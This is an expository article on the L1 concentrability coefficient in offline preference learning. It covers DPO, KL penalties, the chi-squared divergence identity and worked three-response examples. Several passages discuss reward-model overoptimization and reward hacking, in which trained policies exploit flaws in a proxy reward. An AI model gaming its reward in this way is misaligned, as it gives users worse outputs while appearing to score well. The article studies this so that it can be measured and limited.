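# The L1 Concentrability Coefficient for Offline Preference Data

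## What problem does the coefficient address?

The L1 concentrability coefficient measures how well a fixed set of preference judgments, collected on one language model's responses, covers the responses of a second model. It is the average, over the second model's responses, of how many times likelier each response is under that model than under the model that generated the data. Coefficients of this kind come from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose good actions using data collected in advance. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this one to analyse how language models learn from preferences.

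### Preference data

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and generates another, the response. It builds the response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Theorists therefore treat a language model as a policy, which is a rule π that gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x) for each prompt x. The whole response counts as a single action. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reasonable simplification, since only the text written so far changes during generation. The set of possible responses is finite but combinatorially large, and any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of it.

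To build an offline preference dataset, someone draws a prompt x from a distribution ρ, samples two responses independently from a reference policy π_ref, and asks a labeller which is better. Repeating this n times gives n labelled pairs. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the reference policy is a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good example answers. "Offline" means that data collection stops before training starts, so nobody labels the new responses that the model produces as it changes.

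Some experiments follow this scheme closely. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from one fixed model and split them into 300,000 pairs. Datasets for production models are less uniform. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the models' developers generated responses with a pool of 24 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, had another model score them, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, producing 245,898 pairs. No single policy generated those pairs, and because the rule keeps the extremes, the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. Similarly, half of the 250,000 single-turn pairs for OLMo 3, an open model, come from a pool of 23 models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference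 Optimization* (2026). Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) add in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that small models often train on responses from large proprietary ones, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see. The theory and the coefficient nevertheless start from the simpler case in which both responses come from one known π_ref.

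### From labels to a reward model

To learn from the labels one needs an assumption about how they come about. Nearly all of this literature adopts the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

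Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The labels are therefore noisy even when the labeller follows this model. When Aouad and colleagues drew their 300,000 labels from the model instead of always marking the better response as the winner, 33.6% of the labels changed. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

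A reward model is a function r̂ fitted to these labels that scores responses. The usual method is maximum likelihood: among all the functions r that the chosen model class can represent, take the one under which the observed labels are most probable. Write $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in pair i and $y_i^-$ for the other one. Then

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

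Only differences between two responses to the same prompt enter this sum. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt does not change the probability of any label, so no amount of data can determine the absolute level of reward. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a quantity that depends on the prompt, and show that this ambiguity is harmless because equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy in the training problem below. The data can show which responses to a given prompt are better than others, and by how much.

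### What training tries to achieve

The quality of a policy is its expected reward, the average true reward when prompts come from ρ and responses from the policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

Here 𝔼 stands for the average over the draws named in its subscript. Training produces a learned policy π̂, and theorists judge it against some other policy π, the comparator, by its regret, J(π) − J(π̂). A regret of 0.1 means that the comparator earns 0.1 more reward per response on average. The comparator need not be the best policy imaginable. One may ask how π̂ fares against any policy at all, and a good part of the theory turns on which comparators a method can match with the data it has. (The unknown level of reward for each prompt does no damage here, since both policies face the same prompts and it cancels.)

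Since r* is out of reach, training has to work with r̂. The standard approach adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right].$$

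The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of parting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes such a penalty at each token, with the stated purpose of keeping training from exploiting the reward model. The problem has an exact solution,

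$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Training, in other words, reweights the reference policy. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, when β = 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, turns this formula around. Solved for the reward, it reads r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it vanishes from any difference between two responses to that prompt, and such differences are all that the labels depend on. One can therefore put the policy straight into the likelihood and skip the separate reward model:

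$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^+|x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^-|x_i)}\right).$$

In DPO, the policy also serves as a reward model. Its implicit score for a response is β times the log of the likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO takes little compute because it needs no sampling during training, but it has the same weakness as any method that relies on a fixed set of labels.

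### Where the data run out

A small example shows this weakness. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses. A has true reward 1, while B and C have true reward 0. The reference policy produces A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%. A dataset of 1,000 pairs then contains around 480 comparisons of A with B, enough to estimate the gap between their rewards to within about a tenth of a point. C appears in about two comparisons. If it appears in exactly two, it has roughly a one-in-eight chance of winning both by luck, in which case maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the model class allows. Suppose that maximum is 3, and that A and B are correctly scored at 1 and 0. The exact solution above then gives the following policies.

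| Policy | A | B | C | Average score from r̂ | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 84.7% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 16.7% | 0.2% | 83.1% | 2.66 | 0.17 |

With the stronger penalty, training works as intended, and most of the gain comes from a sound preference for A over B. When β is halved, the policy shifts to C, and the score more than doubles while the true reward drops well below its starting point. The reward model is the same in the last two rows. It would still predict labels on fresh pairs from the reference policy nearly as well as possible, because C almost never appears in those pairs.

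The coefficient addresses distribution shift, which occurs when the labels come from one distribution of responses and the trained policy produces another. Training causes this shift by moving probability toward responses with high scores. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. Barla and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose estimated rewards are almost equal, but the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. A method that simply maximizes the estimated reward r̂ picks the response with the less certain estimate.

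In real models, whole styles of response play the role of C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) separate two explanations for such failures. The reward model may be wrong on responses unlike its training data, or it may have learned a spurious correlation from that data. Coverage bears directly on the first, but a labeller biased towards apologies would mislead the reward model however well the data covered the policy.

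The last two rows of the table show overoptimization on a small scale: true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, so that they could compute the "true" reward of any response. They trained other reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimized policies against these proxies. The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Training the proxies on more data raised the true reward and narrowed its gap from the proxy score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in DPO, even though it has no separate reward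 model.

More data of the same kind helps only slowly, however. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest true reward reached before the decline grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Labelling the changing policy's own responses addresses the problem more directly. Starting from one checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, its developers found that offline DPO left the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, almost unchanged (80.0 against 80.2), while a version that samples and judges fresh responses throughout training raised it to 86.1. The two versions used different judges, so fresh responses may not account for the whole difference. Fresh labels also cost money, and for many datasets the original labellers are no longer available.

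Huang and colleagues distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting because it concerns alternatives the data never tested. In the three-response example, these alternatives are easy to identify. The 1,000 pairs are good evidence about a policy that shifts probability from B to A, but almost worthless for judging one that produces C about 830 times as often as the reference policy did. With a real language model, nobody can list the responses and count the labels behind each. The problem is therefore to judge whether data from π_ref can be trusted for training or evaluating a policy π, using the probabilities that the two policies assign to responses.

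## How is the coefficient defined, and what values does it take?

### The definition

For a target policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the L1 concentrability coefficient is the mean likelihood ratio when prompts come from ρ and responses come from π:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right].$$

An answer that both models give equally often counts as 1 in this average, and an answer that the target gives 50 times as often counts as 50.

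Writing the average as a sum produces a square, because π(y|x) appears once as the weight of a response and again inside the ratio:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y|x)\cdot\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}.$$

In the example with one prompt and three responses, the reference policy gave A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%. The columns for A, B and C below show each response's contribution to the sum, π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x).

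| Target policy | A | B | C | Coefficient | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy itself | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 5.94 | 7.15 | 77 |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 690 | 690 | 831 |

The policy trained with β = 0.5 produces C only 7.7% of the time, yet C accounts for 83% of that policy's coefficient. The policy that always answers A has changed its behaviour a good deal, but its coefficient stays below 2 because A is common in the data.

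The same sum is also an average over the reference model's responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by π_ref(y|x) gives

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

So the mean ratio under the target equals the mean squared ratio under the reference. The L1 norm of a function under a distribution is the mean of its absolute value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the mean of its square. The coefficient is therefore the L1 norm of the likelihood ratio under π and the squared L2 norm of the same ratio under π_ref, which makes its name confusing. Writers who average over the data prefer the second reading, which is why *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "ℓ2 single-policy concentrability". Huang and colleagues use "L1 coverage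 coefficient" and "L1 concentrability coefficient" interchangeably.

### Where "concentrability" comes from

In reinforcement learning generally, an agent's actions affect which states it reaches next, so an agent with a new policy may spend most of its time in states that the dataset hardly contains. Rémi Munos introduced the first coefficient for this risk in 2003 and a different one in 2005, according to a short history in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021). His *Tutorial notes on Sampling Based Fitted Dynamic Programming* give the basic condition. If μ is the distribution of states in the data, there must be a constant C(μ) such that, from any state and after any action, the probability of reaching a given next state is at most C(μ) times that state's probability under μ. A related condition limits the discounted average of the state distributions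 at later steps. The constant limits how far an agent can concentrate its visits in states with little data, so *Performance Bounds in L_p norm for Approximate Value Iteration* calls it a "concentration coefficient".

Such constants describe the worst case, so a single badly covered state can determine their value. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaces the largest ratio with the root mean square of the ratio under the data distribution. It argues that a large ratio does little harm if it occurs only on states that have very small probability under the data distribution. Its example is a chain of N states with uniform data and a policy that drifts toward the first state. The largest ratio tends to N, while the paper's coefficient tends to √N, or about 32 for a chain of 1,000 states. This gap comes entirely from the square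 root. When squared, as later papers write it, the coefficient also tends to N, because the policy ends up in a single state. Averaging itself makes a difference when the ratio varies across what the target policy does, as in the third row of the table above.

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the square root and took the largest mean squared ratio over all the policies that the learner might output. They also replaced the separate ratios for each time step with one that compares how often a policy visits each state-action pair over its whole run, with later steps discounted, to how often the data contain that pair. This second change matters more than the change of norm. On a long chain with only one possible policy, and data from that policy, the new coefficient is 1, as it should be, whereas any coefficient built from separate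 time steps is at least 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines the coefficient for one policy at a time, usually the best one, but keeps the maximum ratio. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) calls the averaged version "L1-concentrability" and traces it to the 2010 and 2020 papers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still defines single-policy concentrability by the maximum ratio, so "concentrability" without a definition can mean either version.

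The definition is much simpler for language models if a whole response counts as one action, because there are then no later states. The pair (x, y) has probability ρ(x)π(y|x) under the target and ρ(x)π_ref(y|x) in the data, so ρ(x) cancels and only the likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) remains. Huang and colleagues apply this form of the coefficient to preference data.

The cancellation assumes that the prompts in the dataset and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. If users send prompts from another distribution ρ′, the true ratio has an extra factor ρ′(x)/ρ(x), which C(π) omits. A policy identical to π_ref therefore has C(π) = 1 even if the dataset contains almost no prompts like the ones users send. Rashidinejad and colleagues' condition for one-step problems accounts for this difference by dividing the probability of a situation in use by the joint probability of that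 situation and the right action in the data.

### The smallest and largest values

The coefficient is never below 1. To see why, take one prompt and average the plain likelihood ratio, without the square, over responses from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right] = \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\cdot\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} = \sum_y \pi(y|x) = 1.$$

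C(π) is infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref cannot. Otherwise, for each prompt, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) has mean 1 under π_ref. The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so the mean squared ratio is at least 1. It equals 1 only when the ratio is the same for every response, and since the mean is 1, the two policies must then be identical on that prompt. Averaging over prompts gives C(π) ≥ 1, with equality exactly when the policies agree on every prompt that ρ can produce. The excess over 1 is the variance of the ratio under π_ref, which is also the chi-squared divergence between the policies.

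From above, the maximum ratio C∞ limits the coefficient, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Xie and Jiang prove the same thing from the other side, using draws from the data. Writing w for the ratio, they replace one of the two factors in w² by its largest possible value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[w^2] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[C_\infty\, w] = C_\infty\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[w] = C_\infty.$$

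The coefficient equals the maximum ratio C∞ only if the ratio is C∞ on every response that π gives. Such a policy gives zero probability to some of the reference policy's responses and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by C∞. For other policies, C∞ is larger than the coefficient. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that C∞ can be exponentially large while the coefficient remains small for policies whose probabilities are normalized exponentials.

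If a prompt has finitely many possible responses, the largest coefficient any policy can have on that prompt is one divided by the smallest reference probability. In the three-response example, this maximum is 1,000, and the policy that always answers C reaches it.

The coefficient is infinite if π gives positive probability to a response that π_ref never produces. Farahmand and colleagues include this case in their definition, and Huang and colleagues avoid it by assuming that π_ref gives every response some probability. A neural language model satisfies that assumption because its last step gives every token a positive probability. But sampling software often keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. The policy that generated the data then gives most strings zero probability, so the coefficient is, strictly speaking, infinite for a target policy that samples from its full distribution.

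Amortila and colleagues avoid infinite values by adding a small multiple of the target's own probability to the denominator. In the notation used here, they average π/(π_ref + επ) instead of π/π_ref. No ratio can then exceed 1/ε, so a response missing from the data counts for at most 1/ε instead of infinity. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary coefficient.

When there are infinitely many responses, the coefficient can be infinite even if π_ref gives each of them positive probability and every ratio is therefore finite. The last case below includes an example.

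### Four cases

Suppose the target always gives the same response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability p. The sum has one term, 1²/p, so the coefficient is 1/p. It is 2 for a response that the reference policy gives half the time and a million for one it gives one time in a million. For a policy that always takes one action, the coverage condition of Rashidinejad and colleagues reduces to the same number, because the average and the maximum of a single ratio are equal. Any particular long answer from a language model has a tiny probability, so a model that always writes the same essay has an enormous coefficient, however good the essay is.

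Now let the target be the reference policy restricted to a set of responses, such as those that pass a test. One can sample from it by drawing from π_ref and discarding the failures. If a share p of the reference model's responses pass, each passing response becomes 1/p times as likely as under π_ref, and the failures have probability zero. Every response that the target gives therefore has the ratio 1/p, so the coefficient is again 1/p. It depends only on the total probability that π_ref gives to the passing responses, however rare each one is. For example, if half of the reference model's essays contain no factual errors, a policy restricted to those essays has a coefficient of 2, even if the reference model would almost never write the same essay twice.

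Best-of-N sampling is a gentler kind of selection and a common one in practice. It draws N responses from π_ref, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Assume that no two responses have the same score and that no single response carries a noticeable share of the probability. Rank the responses by score, and let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below a given one. For a random response from π_ref, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N has rank at most u only if all N do, which happens with probability $u^N$. The density of its rank is the derivative of this, $N u^{N-1}$. Since the density under π_ref is 1, that expression is also the likelihood ratio, and

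$$C(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}) = \int_0^1 \left(N u^{N-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) calculates the corresponding integral for the chi-squared divergence as (N−1)²/(2N−1), which is 1 less than the coefficient. For N = 16, the coefficient is 256/31, or about 8.26, while the maximum ratio is 16. For large N, the coefficient is close to N/2, so doubling the number of samples roughly doubles it.

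Real models have coefficients at or below the value this formula gives, because repeated responses and ties leave less room for selection. The three-response example is an extreme case. When its mistaken reward model, which ranks C above A and A above B, picks the best of 16 responses, it picks A 98.4% of the time and C 1.6% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 1.87. As N increases further, the coefficient rises toward 1,000, its value when the policy always answers C.

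For the remaining case, replace the response by a single number. Let π_ref draw it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let π draw it from the same distribution shifted to mean μ. Dividing the two densities gives the ratio exp(μy − μ²/2). A draw from π has the form y = μ + z, where z is a standard normal variable, so the ratio becomes exp(μ²/2 + μz). The mean of exp(μz) is exp(μ²/2), and therefore

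$$C(\pi) = e^{\mu^2/2}\cdot e^{\mu^2/2} = e^{\mu^2}.$$

A shift of one standard deviation gives an average ratio of 2.7, a shift of two gives 54.6, and a shift of three gives about 8,100. The maximum ratio is infinite for any shift, however small, because exp(μy − μ²/2) grows without limit as y does, so a worst-case coefficient doesn't distinguish small shifts from large ones. The average does, but it is far from a typical value. At μ = 2 the median ratio is only 7.4, about 84% of the target's draws have a ratio below the mean, and the 2.3% of draws with the largest ratios contribute half of the mean.

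This example is close to language-model training. The exact solution of the KL-penalized problem multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β). If the scores of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, this shifts the distribution upward by s/β standard deviations without changing its width. The trained policy then has a coefficient of exp(s²/β²). With s = 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the coefficient from 2.7 to 54.6, and lowering β to 0.25 raises the coefficient to about 8.9 million. Scores from a real reward model have a limited range and are only roughly normal, so these figures illustrate how steeply the coefficient grows and are not predictions.

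Changing the width of the distribution can increase the coefficient more than shifting its mean. If π has mean 0 but variance v, the same kind of integral gives $1/\sqrt{v(2-v)}$ for v below 2. The coefficient is only 2.3 at v = 1.9, but it is infinite from v = 2 onward because the squared density of π falls off too slowly, relative to the reference density, for the integral to converge.

### Averaging over prompts

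The examples so far involve one prompt. A dataset has many, and C(π) averages over them. The coefficient for a single prompt is

$$C(\pi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[C(\pi;x)\big].$$

Everything about the range carries over, so the per-prompt coefficient is at least 1 and at most the maximum ratio for that prompt.

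Because C(π) is an average over prompts, two policies can have the same value but very different coverage. If a policy behaves exactly like the reference model on 99% of prompts and has a per-prompt coefficient of 1,000 on the remaining 1%, its overall coefficient is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. A policy with a coefficient of 10.99 on every prompt has the same C(π), but it is moderately covered throughout, while the first is perfectly covered on most prompts and very badly covered on the rest, which might be the medical questions. None of the first policy's prompts has a coefficient near the average, and the badly covered 1% account for 91% of it.

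Since no prompt has a coefficient below 1, the share of prompts with a coefficient of t or more is at most (C(π) − 1)/(t − 1). For C(π) = 10.99 and t = 1,000, this bound is exactly 1%, so no policy with the same average can have a larger share of prompts at or above 1,000 than the policy just described. The same average also allows about one prompt in 10,000 to have a coefficient of 100,000. If any prompt that ρ can produce has an infinite coefficient, C(π) is infinite, however rare the prompt is.

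The appropriate version depends on the quantity being bounded. Expected reward, J(π), is an average over prompts drawn from ρ, so the overall coefficient suits it. Huang, Block and colleagues use the per-prompt version because they study how to choose a good response to one given prompt, and good coverage of other prompts does not help with that.

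## Why does it equal the chi-squared divergence plus one?

The coefficient for a single prompt is the sum of π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x) over all responses. The chi-squared divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, equals this sum minus 1. Known facts about the divergence therefore carry over to the coefficient.

### f-divergences

The chi-squared divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each member compares two distributions P and Q by averaging some function f of the likelihood ratio over draws from Q:

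$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)\right].$$

The function f must satisfy f(1) = 0 and be convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The ratio has mean 1 under Q, and the mean of a convex function is at least its value at the mean, so the divergence is at least f(1) = 0. If the distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0.

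Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, define several members of the family this way. The function t log t gives the KL divergence, and |t − 1| gives the total variation distance. For the chi-squared divergence they offer two functions, (t − 1)² and t² − 1. At t = 3 the first equals 4 and the second equals 8, yet both give the same divergence, because

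$$t^2 - 1 = (t-1)^2 + 2(t-1),$$

and the extra term 2(t − 1) averages to zero under Q. The second function already contains the result. It makes the divergence equal to the mean squared ratio under the reference policy, which is the coefficient, minus 1.

If Q never gives a response y, the ratio P(y)/Q(y) has a zero denominator, so y instead contributes P(y) times the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. For the chi-squared divergence this limit is infinite, which matches the coefficient, since it is also infinite when the target can produce a response that the reference policy cannot. For total variation the limit is 1, so that distance stays finite.

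### Expanding the square

The same result follows from (t − 1)² by multiplying out the square. For one prompt x,

$$\begin{aligned}
\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref};\,x) &= \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} - 1\right)^2 \\
&= \sum_y \frac{\pi(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} \;-\; 2\sum_y \pi(y|x) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x) \\
&= C(\pi;x) - 2 + 1 \\
&= C(\pi;x) - 1.
\end{aligned}$$

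The third line uses only the fact that each policy's probabilities add up to 1. We can check the equality with the policy trained with β = 0.5 in the three-response example.

| Response | π_ref | π | Ratio | Contribution to χ² | Contribution to C(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.847 | 1.41 | 0.101 | 1.195 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.076 | 0.19 | 0.261 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.077 | 77.05 | 5.784 | 5.937 |
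| Total | 1 | 1 | | 6.146 | 7.146 |

(The last column adds up to 7.147 as printed because of rounding.) The totals differ by 1, but the gap in each row is 2π − π_ref, which is about 1.09 for A, −0.25 for B and 0.15 for C. The trained policy gives B only a fifth as often as the reference policy does, and this departure adds 0.26 to the divergence. B adds almost nothing to the coefficient, which weights each ratio by how often the trained policy gives the response.

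Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the divergence in a form that makes the identity immediate, as an average over the target policy's own behaviour:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref};\,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} - 1\right].$$

The general version compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, it reduces to the formula above. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates the same average from samples, using a neural network for the logarithm of each ratio.

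### The variance of the likelihood ratio

The variance of a quantity is its mean squared distance from its mean. Under π_ref the likelihood ratio has mean 1, so the chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio under π_ref. In the example, the ratio for a response drawn from the reference policy is 1.41 about 60% of the time, 0.19 about 40% of the time, and 77 about once in a thousand draws. The variance is 6.15, and the rare response C accounts for 94% of it.

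This variance matters in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another, with each draw weighted by its likelihood ratio. *Deep Importance Sampling based on Regression for Model Inversion and Emulation* (2020) shows that the variance of these weights is the chi-squared divergence. When a few draws carry very large weights, the estimate depends heavily on whether they appear in the sample.

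*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) uses a bound that puts a number on the loss. With m draws and a function whose absolute value is at most M, the mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{4M^2}{m}\left(\chi^2 + 1\right).$$

The paper therefore takes m/(χ² + 1), which equals m/C(π) by the identity, as the effective sample size. In the example, the bound for 1,000 responses from the reference policy is about the same as the bound for 140 responses from the trained policy. The 1 is needed because sampling error remains even when the two distributions are identical. In that case, the divergence is 0 and the effective sample size is m, the actual number of draws.

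### Many prompts

The identity holds for each prompt separately, so it survives averaging over prompts:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref};\,x)\big] = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref};\,x)\big].$$

One can also treat a prompt and its response as a single draw. Since ρ(x) cancels from the ratio of the two policies' joint distributions, the divergence between those distributions equals the average of the per-prompt divergences.

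The joint divergence differs from the per-prompt divergence when users send a different mix of prompts from the one in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has one prompt about cooking, which makes up 90% of its examples, and one about medicine, which makes up the other 10%, while users send the two equally often. Even a policy identical to π_ref then has a joint divergence from the data of 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 − 1, or about 1.78, although its divergence on each prompt is 0.

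The identity also holds outside language modelling. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to estimate a policy's value using data from another process, in problems where actions affect later states. When the method treats every state-action pair separately, its coverage parameter is again, up to a constant shift, a chi-squared divergence, here comparing the pairs the policy visits with those in the data.

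### One symbol, three quantities

Papers attach the name "chi-squared divergence" to different numbers. Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)} - 1\right)^2\right], \qquad C(\pi) = 1 + 2D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

In equation 6, where they turn this divergence into a training penalty, they reuse its symbol for the mean likelihood ratio, which is C(π). They acknowledge in their third footnote that the two versions differ by a scale and a shift, and say that neither matters for a penalty.

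| Quantity | In terms of C(π) | Trained, β = 0.5 | Reference policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | C(π) | 7.15 | 1 |
| Chi-squared divergence | C(π) − 1 | 6.15 | 0 |
| Half chi-squared | (C(π) − 1)/2 | 3.07 | 0 |

The footnote is right about penalties of the form βC(π). Maximizing J(π) − βC(π) is the same as maximizing J(π) − βχ² − β, and the final β is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. The factor of one half only rescales β. A penalty of 0.1 times χ² equals a penalty of 0.2 times ½χ², so values of β from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable.

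The added one does matter when the penalty is a square root. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of χ², which rises from 0 to 0.1 as χ² rises from 0 to 0.01. The square root of C(π) rises only from 1 to about 1.005, so a penalty that used C(π) instead would increase by about a twentieth as much for the same departure from the reference policy.

Both the scale and the shift affect the answer a bound gives. Using half chi-squared in the formula m/(χ² + 1) raises the effective sample size in the example from 140 to 246. Leaving out the 1 makes the effective sample size appear infinite for a policy identical to π_ref, where χ² is 0. The main regret bound of Huang and colleagues is proportional to the square root of C(π) and omits constant factors, so an extra factor of 2 does little harm there. The shift still matters for policies close to π_ref. If χ² replaced C(π), the bound would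 imply that their method matches the reference policy with no error, however few comparisons it has. With C(π) = 1, the actual bound leaves an error that shrinks as the data grow.

### What the coefficient inherits

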